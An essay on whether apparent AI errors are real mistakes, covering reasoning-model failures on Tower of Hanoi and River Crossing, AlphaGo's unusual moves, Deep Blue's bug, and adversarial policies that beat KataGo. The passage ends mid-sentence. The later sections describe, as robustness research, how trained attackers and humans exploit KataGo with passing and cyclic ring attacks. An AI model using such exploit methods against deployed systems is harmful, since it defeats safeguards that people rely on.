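Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, Claude was almost perfect. From about eight disks, or 255 moves, its accuracy collapsed, and all the models fell to near zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Just before the collapse, the models began writing less intermediate text, although they had plenty of tokens left.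 Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. On River Crossing, Claude could fail with just three pairs, after about four correct moves of the eleven needed. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current models may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The first well-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, had no solution. The grader gave models zero on these puzzles, and would have given zero even to a model that correctly said they were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

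Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of output tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full Hanoi solution with n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). For 12 disks that is 40,950 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but for 13 disks it is 81,910, which doesn't. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. But the final answer for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models stop early without being cut off. One model had broken off a solution, writing that this was to avoid making it too long.

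Models cutting their answers short can't be the main explanation, because that would leave a list of correct moves that ends too soon, and these models also broke the rules. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with randomness on.

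Lawsen's last experiment changed the answer format to a short program, in the language Lua, that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, and the Apple experiment with the procedure in the prompt had already shown that models could fail to carry out a procedure they had been given. Shojaee and colleagues compare the request for tools to a student who objects to integrating by hand because software can do it. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what the network can do unaided, but if the aim is to solve the puzzle, the system should be allowed to write the program.

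Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. If length were the whole problem, the model should then have succeeded, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. In most trials, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

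Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which Claude had failed a few months earlier. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which have a simple solution. Two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so nobody ever has to leave their own agent, and these two moves repeat until everyone is across. With three seats, pairs have to split up. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty here, since the model did worst on four and five pairs with a boat for three, which take far fewer moves than the 100-pair puzzles.

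Why does accuracy on Hanoi fall off so sharply? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that involves no collapse of reasoning. At each step of a long, repetitive task, the model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter from many that look alike. It does this slightly imprecisely. The small errors add up, and once they cross a threshold the model produces a wrong token. With some further assumptions, this gives a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

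a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

As an illustration, if r is 0.0001 and c is the number of moves in a Hanoi solution, accuracy is practically 100% with five disks, 92% with six, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the same noise builds up over about twice as many steps. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, the result looks like a sudden collapse, even though nothing special happens at seven disks.

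Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases, deviated somewhat in others and failed completely in one. Their account also makes the most puzzling Apple result less surprising, because if a model already knows the procedure but makes mistakes carrying it out, giving it the procedure again won't help. Turning off random token selection wouldn't help either, because the noise is in the network's calculations.

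Much of the narrow claim has survived. Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps without tools, and neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles explains that. The weakness persisted in the next generation. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nine puzzles and included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, again describes a sharp collapse as Hanoi solutions get longer. The River Crossing results above five pairs were worthless, and Claude's failure with three pairs was a weakness of that model. The talk of fundamental barriers has held up worst. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge and a later Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis seventeen months after the original paper came out.

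### What an excuse has to predict

The main objection to this argument is that it can excuse any failure. A defender can always say that the prompt was confusing, the time too short or the format unnatural. If no failure ever counts against a model, we learn nothing from its failures or from the claim that it is competent.

An excuse for an error should be treated as a hypothesis. It should name a specific obstacle and predict where errors will occur, preferably before anyone looks. Saying that the model was probably distracted doesn't predict anything. Lawsen's explanation, an output limit, did make a prediction, but it was wrong. It predicted failures from 13 disks upwards, and they began at seven or eight. Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts the shape of an entire curve, so its one complete failure is informative.

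If an obstacle caused the error, performance should also recover when someone removes it, as it did when Lampinen added examples and when Transluce switched off the neurons. By Bayes' theorem, the recovery is strong evidence for this explanation only if it is much more likely when the obstacle was to blame than when the model lacked the ability. A remedy that supplies the ability doesn't meet this condition. For example, any model that can copy will answer correctly if the prompt contains the answer.

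The best experiments therefore change one thing at a time. *LEAD* (2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, puts the best strategy in the prompt and has the model write each move and the resulting position. This separates wrong moves from correct moves followed by a wrong position. In one condition, the model gets only the current position and has to produce a single move. A model that succeeds there but fails on the full sequence can apply the rule but has trouble applying it repeatedly.

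Sometimes a subject still fails after the test is made fairer. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes an attempt to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Speech was an unfair test because chimpanzees can't pronounce English. But Nim never mastered the grammar of sign language either, which strengthened the case for a real difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans.

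Firestone found a parallel in the image-recognition networks of the time. Kim and colleagues had trained nine of them to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. People did better, which blurry human eyesight couldn't explain. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings and bees manage similar tasks. On one of the same-different problems, people needed six examples, while the best network still did not perform significantly above chance after a million.

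## The case that people misjudge unfamiliar strategies as mistakes

The two previous cases offer different explanations for a real mistake by the machine. But in a game like Go, the person who calls a move a mistake may be wrong, because the program can be stronger than anyone available to judge its moves. The best-documented examples come from March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, and in the game it lost it made a real blunder that can be compared with the apparent ones.

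### How professionals read the first two games

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The player who moves second gets compensation, 7.5 points in this match, so the smallest possible win is half a point.

Commentators on the first game saw about as many errors by AlphaGo as by Lee, according to Silicon Republic's *AlphaGo gets first blood in historic Go battle with Lee Sedol*. In the second game they could not agree on who was ahead. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the team became less confident because the professionals changed their minds, even as AlphaGo's estimate of its chances kept rising. Lee resigned when he was more than 10 points behind.

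AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol was the 37th of their second game, a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players usually fight over the sides on the third and fourth lines, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take too much territory underneath it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written the next day, records a first impression of "a beginner move" that let Lee secure the whole right side. Lee took more than 15 minutes to reply. He then felt he had to defend further up the board, and by the end of the game AlphaGo had pushed him back two rows on the side that the move had seemed to give him. Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

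Some expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches of the second game, but Lee said afterwards that he never felt he was leading, as Conn (2016) reported in *The Human Dethroning Continues*. AlphaGo's estimate matched Lee's view, but that estimate was itself part of the dispute. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises the question of who, other than AlphaGo, could now check the commentators. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good either, since a strong player can win despite a weak move.

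Better evidence came when professionals tried the program's ideas against each other. They took up an early corner invasion that teachers had long told pupils to avoid, and DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move was impossible to play any more. Redmond reviewed a game by a later version of AlphaGo for the American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series* (2017) and remarked that the program had succeeded with a move "that we thought to be bad".

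### Winning by half a point

Many of AlphaGo's odd moves make sense given that its training rewarded all wins equally, whatever the margin, so it picked moves only by their estimated probability of winning.

Suppose AlphaGo can choose between two moves late in a game. Move A wins by 20 points with probability 0.85, and move B wins by half a point with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the losses, when they happen, are by 10 points. The average margins are then

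A: 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 10 = 15.5 points

B: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.025 points

AlphaGo loses 15 games in 100 after move A and 5 in 100 after move B. A program that maximises its probability of winning therefore plays B, and so should a person who only wants to win. Anyone who judges by territory will think B is a terrible move, because it gives up more than 15 points and leaves AlphaGo slightly behind on average.

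When several moves have nearly the same probability of winning, a Go program trained only to win isn't rewarded for choosing the one that gains more points, so it may give up points without making the win any safer. These moves look careless, and in a sense they are, but they barely affect the probability of winning. In May 2017, a later version of AlphaGo won one of its three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by only half a point. People who concluded from that score that the two were almost equal were probably wrong, and Ke lost the other two games as well. Some later programs, including the open-source KataGo, add a small reward for points and give fewer of them away.

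The same objective produces different oddities when the program is losing. If a solid move loses by half a point 97% of the time and a crude trap loses by 10 points 96% of the time, the program sets the trap. Mile Gu, a physicist quoted by 9to5Google, explained AlphaGo's desperate play at the end of the fourth game as a search for moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent found the one right answer. Lee found the right answers, so the traps only put AlphaGo further behind.

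This holds only if the program's probabilities are roughly right. If the true chance of winning with move B were 0.80, B would be a mistake and the commentators would be right to complain about the lost points. People like a large lead partly because they don't trust their own counting, and a large lead would likewise protect a program whose estimates are unreliable.

### Yudkowsky's argument and his correction

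Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, turned this into a general argument after the second game. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he argued that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better, rather than that AlphaGo made an inferior move.

Yudkowsky calls the property behind this instrumental efficiency. A system is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any systematic way in which its choices fall short of the best ones. It doesn't have to be perfect. Share prices are often wrong, in the sense that they later move a long way, but an ordinary investor can't predict the direction, and a hunch that a share is too cheap is mostly evidence about the investor. Yudkowsky argued that professional Go players were in the same position with AlphaGo. The game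 looked even to them, while Lee's chances were probably shrinking steadily because of moves whose effect no human could see.

We can write the argument down with Bayes' theorem. Let m be the share of a program's moves that are real mistakes, d the probability that an expert objects to a real mistake, and f the probability that the expert objects to a good move. The probability that a move is a mistake, given that the expert objects to it, is

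md / (md + (1 − m)f)

Suppose the program makes a mistake on 1 move in 100, and the expert objects to 80% of the mistakes and 5% of the good moves. In 1,000 moves, the expert objects to 8 of the 10 mistakes and about 50 of the 990 good moves. Even though the expert is quite good, only about 14% of the objections are right.

The premise is easy to overstate, because people who cannot beat a program can still see some of its mistakes. A chess fan with no hope against a grandmaster can still see when the grandmaster leaves a queen where a pawn can take it. The argument needs a high f relative to m, and f falls when an objection comes with evidence that other people can check. If the expert shows a sequence of moves that punishes the program's choice, and no one can find a better defence, f might be 0.1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the objection is then right 89% of the time. The argument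 therefore does not excuse a language model that miscounts coffee mugs, since anyone can count the mugs again and the probability of wrongly objecting to a correct count is tiny.

The premise also fails if m is much higher in some kinds of position than in others. If the program goes wrong on a quarter of its moves in some unusual type of fight, and f is back at 5%, the same expert is right in 84% of objections there. An average over all of a program's games would not show this.

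Lee won the fourth game soon after Yudkowsky published his essay. In a correction, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing mostly moves that only look stupid, "plus a few 'stupid' moves that are actually stupid". He also introduced the Kasparov Window, named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov. This is the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand the flaw, exploit it and sometimes win. Yudkowsky wrote that the window might be wider than he had thought. He also doubted the reading of the first three games, since the near-even positions might have come from a quirk of AlphaGo's search and not from play too deep for people to follow.

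Yudkowsky kept the original argument "without amendment" for chess because, he argued, machines had left the window years before. That is a good rule for someone watching an ordinary chess game, though people have since collected positions that strong engines misjudge. In Go, the window turned out to be wide, because amateurs later learned to beat KataGo with an attack that a research team had found.

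### The blunder in game 4

In the fourth game, AlphaGo, playing Black, built a large area in the centre and held a strong position. Lee's 78th move was a wedge between Black's stones there. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis told the BBC that AlphaGo had given a vanishingly small probability to Lee playing that move. Google put the probability at 1 in 10,000, the same figure as for AlphaGo's own move 37.

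AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo, as Black, played the odd-numbered moves, so it made four moves, from 79 to 85, before its estimate fell. The program's objective may explain some of the strange point-losing moves it played later, when the estimate was already low, but it can't explain move 79, which AlphaGo chose while it still estimated that it was comfortably ahead. Lee won when AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

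At a talk in Leiden that June, DeepMind's Aja Huang offered two possible causes, which a participant copied into wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been weak because it had trained on too few similar positions. Huang put a question mark after both and added that the latest version no longer had the problem. According to the forum summary, the newer version found the correct reply when given the same position, apparently after a lot more training. This shows that the weakness could be fixed, but not how many others remained.

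David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said after the game that it was hard to know where the "holes in its knowledge" would be. beSUCCESS, which printed DeepMind's statements, also quotes the remark that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". DeepMind's researchers came to call such persistent evaluation errors "delusions". According to *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver's remedy was more reinforcement learning, so that the system could find and correct its own errors.

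The human verdict on Lee's move 78 also needs correcting. Commentators called it brilliant, but *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond reviewed the game and was convinced by the next day that the move "didn't actually work". *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after it. If so, the most admired human move of the match was unsound and succeeded because it led to a kind of position AlphaGo misjudged. It was still an excellent move against AlphaGo.

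### An apparent blunder in game 5

Two days later, AlphaGo appeared to blunder again. In a fight in the lower right, it exchanged moves 58 and 59 with Lee, and a group of its stones died. Redmond compared move 48, earlier in the same fight, to the mistake in game 4. At the press conference, Hassabis said that, according to the commentators, AlphaGo had made an early mistake and then caught up.

Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, went through the program's records for DeepMind with two leading Chinese professionals. *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's winning estimate "had barely changed at all" when the stones died. AlphaGo's 60th move would have failed a little earlier, but it now worked because Lee's way of refuting it would have brought the dead stones back to life. By move 68, AlphaGo had sealed Lee into the corner, and its estimate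 was above 70%.

A steady win estimate is weak evidence by itself, since AlphaGo's estimate was also about 70% just after the real blunder in game 4. That estimate collapsed within eight moves, while in game 5 it rose to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144, and Lee resigned a few points behind. If an apparent mistake is a sound choice, the program's forecasts should keep coming true, and an observer can check that without being able to outplay the program.

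Fan does not claim that the exchange was the best move. It was foolish by the standards of a player looking for the best move, and AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game on the spot. The commentators who thought the exchange gave away points were mostly right, but a move can give away points without giving away the game. Confusing these two kinds of mistake may have hurt Lee. At move 79, he turned back to safety when, in Fan's view, he would have pushed out into the centre nine times in ten. Fan thinks the main reason was that Lee believed the captured stones had put him ahead.

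### Sacrifices and invisible patterns

Chess offers a cleaner test, because there are strong programs of a different kind to play against. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues announced in December 2017, learned a game from its rules alone, as *Truth From Zero* (2017) explains. Most chess players begin by learning what the pieces are worth, such as three pawns for a bishop and five for a rook, and the engines of the time gave a lot of weight to these counts. AlphaZero had no built-in piece values, and it would give up pieces for an advantage that showed only much later, such as an opposing king that could never reach safety. An interview in Communications of the ACM describes these sacrifices as "quite shocking to chess players".

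Such a sacrifice is unsound if the opponent can take the material and survive. AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, which examined far more positions per second. In the first published match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with a fixed minute per move and no opening library. In a longer match that Silver and colleagues published in 2018, with more normal time limits, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. These results don't prove that every sacrifice was sound, but if Stockfish could so rarely refute them, the players they shocked could not have done so either.

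The most ambitious version of this argument concerns image classifiers and the invisible alterations that fool them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, argues that many such errors come from patterns that really help to identify objects but that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and then gave it that label. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It classified 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations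 were almost the only thing that connected the training pictures with their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of those classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which they gave every picture the label of the next class in the list. The features people could see were now consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the new classifier still scored 44% on the ordinary photographs.

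Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year by building alterations that fooled a classifier just as well, but training a new classifier on them did not help it recognize real photographs. At least some of these errors are therefore plain bugs. This is compatible with the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which shows only that classifiers rely on some useful patterns that people can't see.

A classifier that calls a dog a cat is wrong even if it relied on a predictive pattern that people can't see. A Go program's strange move can turn out to be good because the rules determine who wins, whatever commentators thought of the move. The classifier's answer can't be vindicated this way, because the person who asked wanted to know which animal was in the picture. The pattern explains the mistake and may even be sensible to learn from the training data, but a car that relied on such patterns to read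 road signs would be dangerous.

### A bug mistaken for depth

Giving a machine the benefit of the doubt can also be a mistake. In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue was losing the first game when, on its 44th move, it put a rook on a square where the piece did nothing useful. Deep Blue resigned a move later.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver gives an explanation of the move that came from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders. A bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it played a random legal one. Kasparov's team worked out that the more natural rook move would also have lost, to a checkmate some twenty moves away. They concluded that Deep Blue had foreseen this and chosen another losing move instead. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw.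 Silver writes that Kasparov's belief that the machine could see so far ahead helped to unsettle him.

The evidence for the bug is testimony from an engineer who was in a position to know and had no obvious motive to invent it. The bug's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. He has denied that anxiety about the rook move explains his play in the second game, and there are other possible explanations, including the strength of Deep Blue's play in that game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* mentions its author's calculation that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue. That is consistent with the bug having unsettled him, but also with almost any other account of a champion under unusual pressure.

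In the same match where Kasparov mistook a random move for deep calculation, he also mistook a calculated move for human help. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up an obvious gain for a quiet move of the sort that a strong human would choose. *Some questions after move 37* (2016) recounts that Kasparov could not believe a computer was capable of it and accused IBM of having a person behind the scenes. He asked to see the computer's logs, which could have shown what the program had calculated before each move, but IBM did not publish them until after the match.

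## The case that blunders expose gaps an opponent can exploit

Six years after Lee Sedol's win exposed a gap in AlphaGo's knowledge, researchers trained a program to find gaps in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human professional. The winning program was otherwise so weak at Go that a novice could beat it.

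A single bad move may be a slip, or a good move that commentators misread. Neither explains a disaster that an opponent can cause in nearly every game. In 2020, Adam Gleave and others trained adversarial policies, opponents built to cause such failures, against simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so general weakness could explain their defeats, but a later target, the Go program KataGo, was much harder to beat.

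### Capture, life and passing

In Go, stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, a 2026 paper on Go-playing language models, uses the standard term atari for a move that leaves a group with one liberty.

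A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. This usually takes two eyes, which are separate empty points enclosed by the group. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group but can't play in either, because a stone placed there would have no liberties. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. A strong player therefore has to judge liberties accurately.

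In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stranded stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which don't require this agreement. Under these rules, each player scores their stones plus the empty areas that touch only their own colour, and a stranded stone normally stays on the board unless the opponent has captured it.

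### Training a player to beat one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their program play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. They trained the program only on its own moves, because training it on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. Anyone who runs a copy of an open-source program has at least this much access. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

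To choose its moves, the adversary used a modified tree search. On its own turns, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate of the adversary's chances after the move, and P(c) is the probability its policy network assigns to the move. N and n(c) count the positions already searched from the current position and from *c*, excluding most positions where KataGo is to move. α is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has barely explored.

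In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own networks, which is reasonable because the opponent is a copy of itself. The important change was that the adversary drew these replies from KataGo's policy network instead. It could therefore plan to exploit a mistake that KataGo was likely to make, even one a good player would never make.

The adversary started with random settings and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions. It moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat KataGo's best network of June 2022 playing without search, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's own network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

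### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes too early, and the adversary ends the game by passing as well. The adversary wins because it gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for much of its own territory, which still contains the adversary's stray stones.

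Two human players would have agreed that these stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily. But its pass was a real mistake under rules that it had practised. Some people suspected that options meant to make KataGo play in a human way had caused the pass, but Wang and colleagues had switched those options off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and its developer, David Wu, estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used rules like these.

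The attack was also easy to prevent. With just 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games to the standard adversary, although a version that used much more compute to simulate KataGo's search still won 88%. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play and loses by 25.5.

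### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a far more serious weakness. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from early 2023, gives a recipe that a good human player can follow:

1. Make a small group inside KataGo's territory, with barely enough room to live. Dead stones can also serve.
2. Let KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a closed ring.
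3. Surround the ring loosely from the outside, so that it can't connect to the rest of the board.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but it often plays elsewhere, choosing the slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead.
5. Fill the last liberty and take the whole ring off the board.

The capture alone usually decides the game. In the sample games on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points. When the attack fails, the adversary has nothing else to rely on, and it loses those sample games by 127.5 to 282.5 points.

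More search helped KataGo surprisingly little:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. In the last row, KataGo examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With only fifty games, the true win rate in that row could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than one would expect from a player that loses to amateurs. Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero, and it won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

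KataGo's own forecasts indicate that its moves in these games are mistakes, unlike AlphaGo's strange exchange in its fifth game against Lee, which turned out to be sound for reasons that people had missed. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. It lowers the estimate only when the ring is about to be captured, often one move before, when it is much too late to save the stones.

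Training the adversary took at most 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Even so, the training would have taken more than 2,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in research at the time, which may help explain why nobody is known to have exploited the weakness in years of public play.

### A winner that loses to a novice

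Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Wang also beat the passing adversary twice, each time by more than 250 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The adversary was at a small disadvantage because its search predicted Wang's moves as if Wang were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the novice would have let it win, since the adversary transferred poorly even to some other versions of KataGo. It could not reliably beat one of KataGo's early networks, which was far weaker than the one it had trained to defeat.

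These results form a circle. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Rating systems can't represent this, because they give each player a single number. In the Elo system used in chess and Go, the expected score of a player rated D points above an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 rating points. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. The adversary beat KataGo at an even higher setting, so it would need a rating above 5,100, and the novice who beat the adversary would need a still higher one, which is absurd. Wang and colleagues extrapolated KataGo's rating from games against other programs, assuming that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. That assumption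 works among ordinary players but fails badly for an opponent trained to exploit one program.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on two programs it had never played. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. In a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the team pointed out that a player who won even 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the world's best 250. The adversary loses to novices, so it could hardly have won any of these games by ordinary skill, and it won them with the same attack on a ring.

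Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on the online server KGS. Pelrine lost the other game despite capturing the ring as planned, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

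Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Pelrine had to apply the idea to new positions against opponents that made different moves, so the weakness must cover a whole family of positions, not just one memorised sequence of moves that KataGo happened to answer badly. The human wins also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the program under attack, since someone can find a weakness in an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

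### Three attempts at a repair

An experienced player can explain in a minute how to avoid the trap, even to a beginner. Wu began teaching KataGo the same lesson in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games in its public training run from positions with a dangerous ring. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

The training worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo beat it in about 94% of games without search and in all 50 games of a test with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary still attacked by building a ring, but in a slightly different way.

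In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. The table gives the main results alongside Wang and colleagues' results for 2022 and May 2023. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier version it was built from, with the computing used to train its target.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
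|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
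| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The original adversary's share is 10% here and 14% in the earlier paper because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training cost higher.)

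The figures show that teaching KataGo known attack positions didn't stop new attacks of the same kind. Adapting an existing attacker from the May 2023 network to the May 2024 network took only about 290 more processor-days. The figures don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because the attackers differed and had different amounts of training.

The gift attack was new. In its decisive position, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The delay revives one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for the moves the rule prohibits. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. Unlike the ring attacks, the gift attack worked much less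 well when KataGo searched more.

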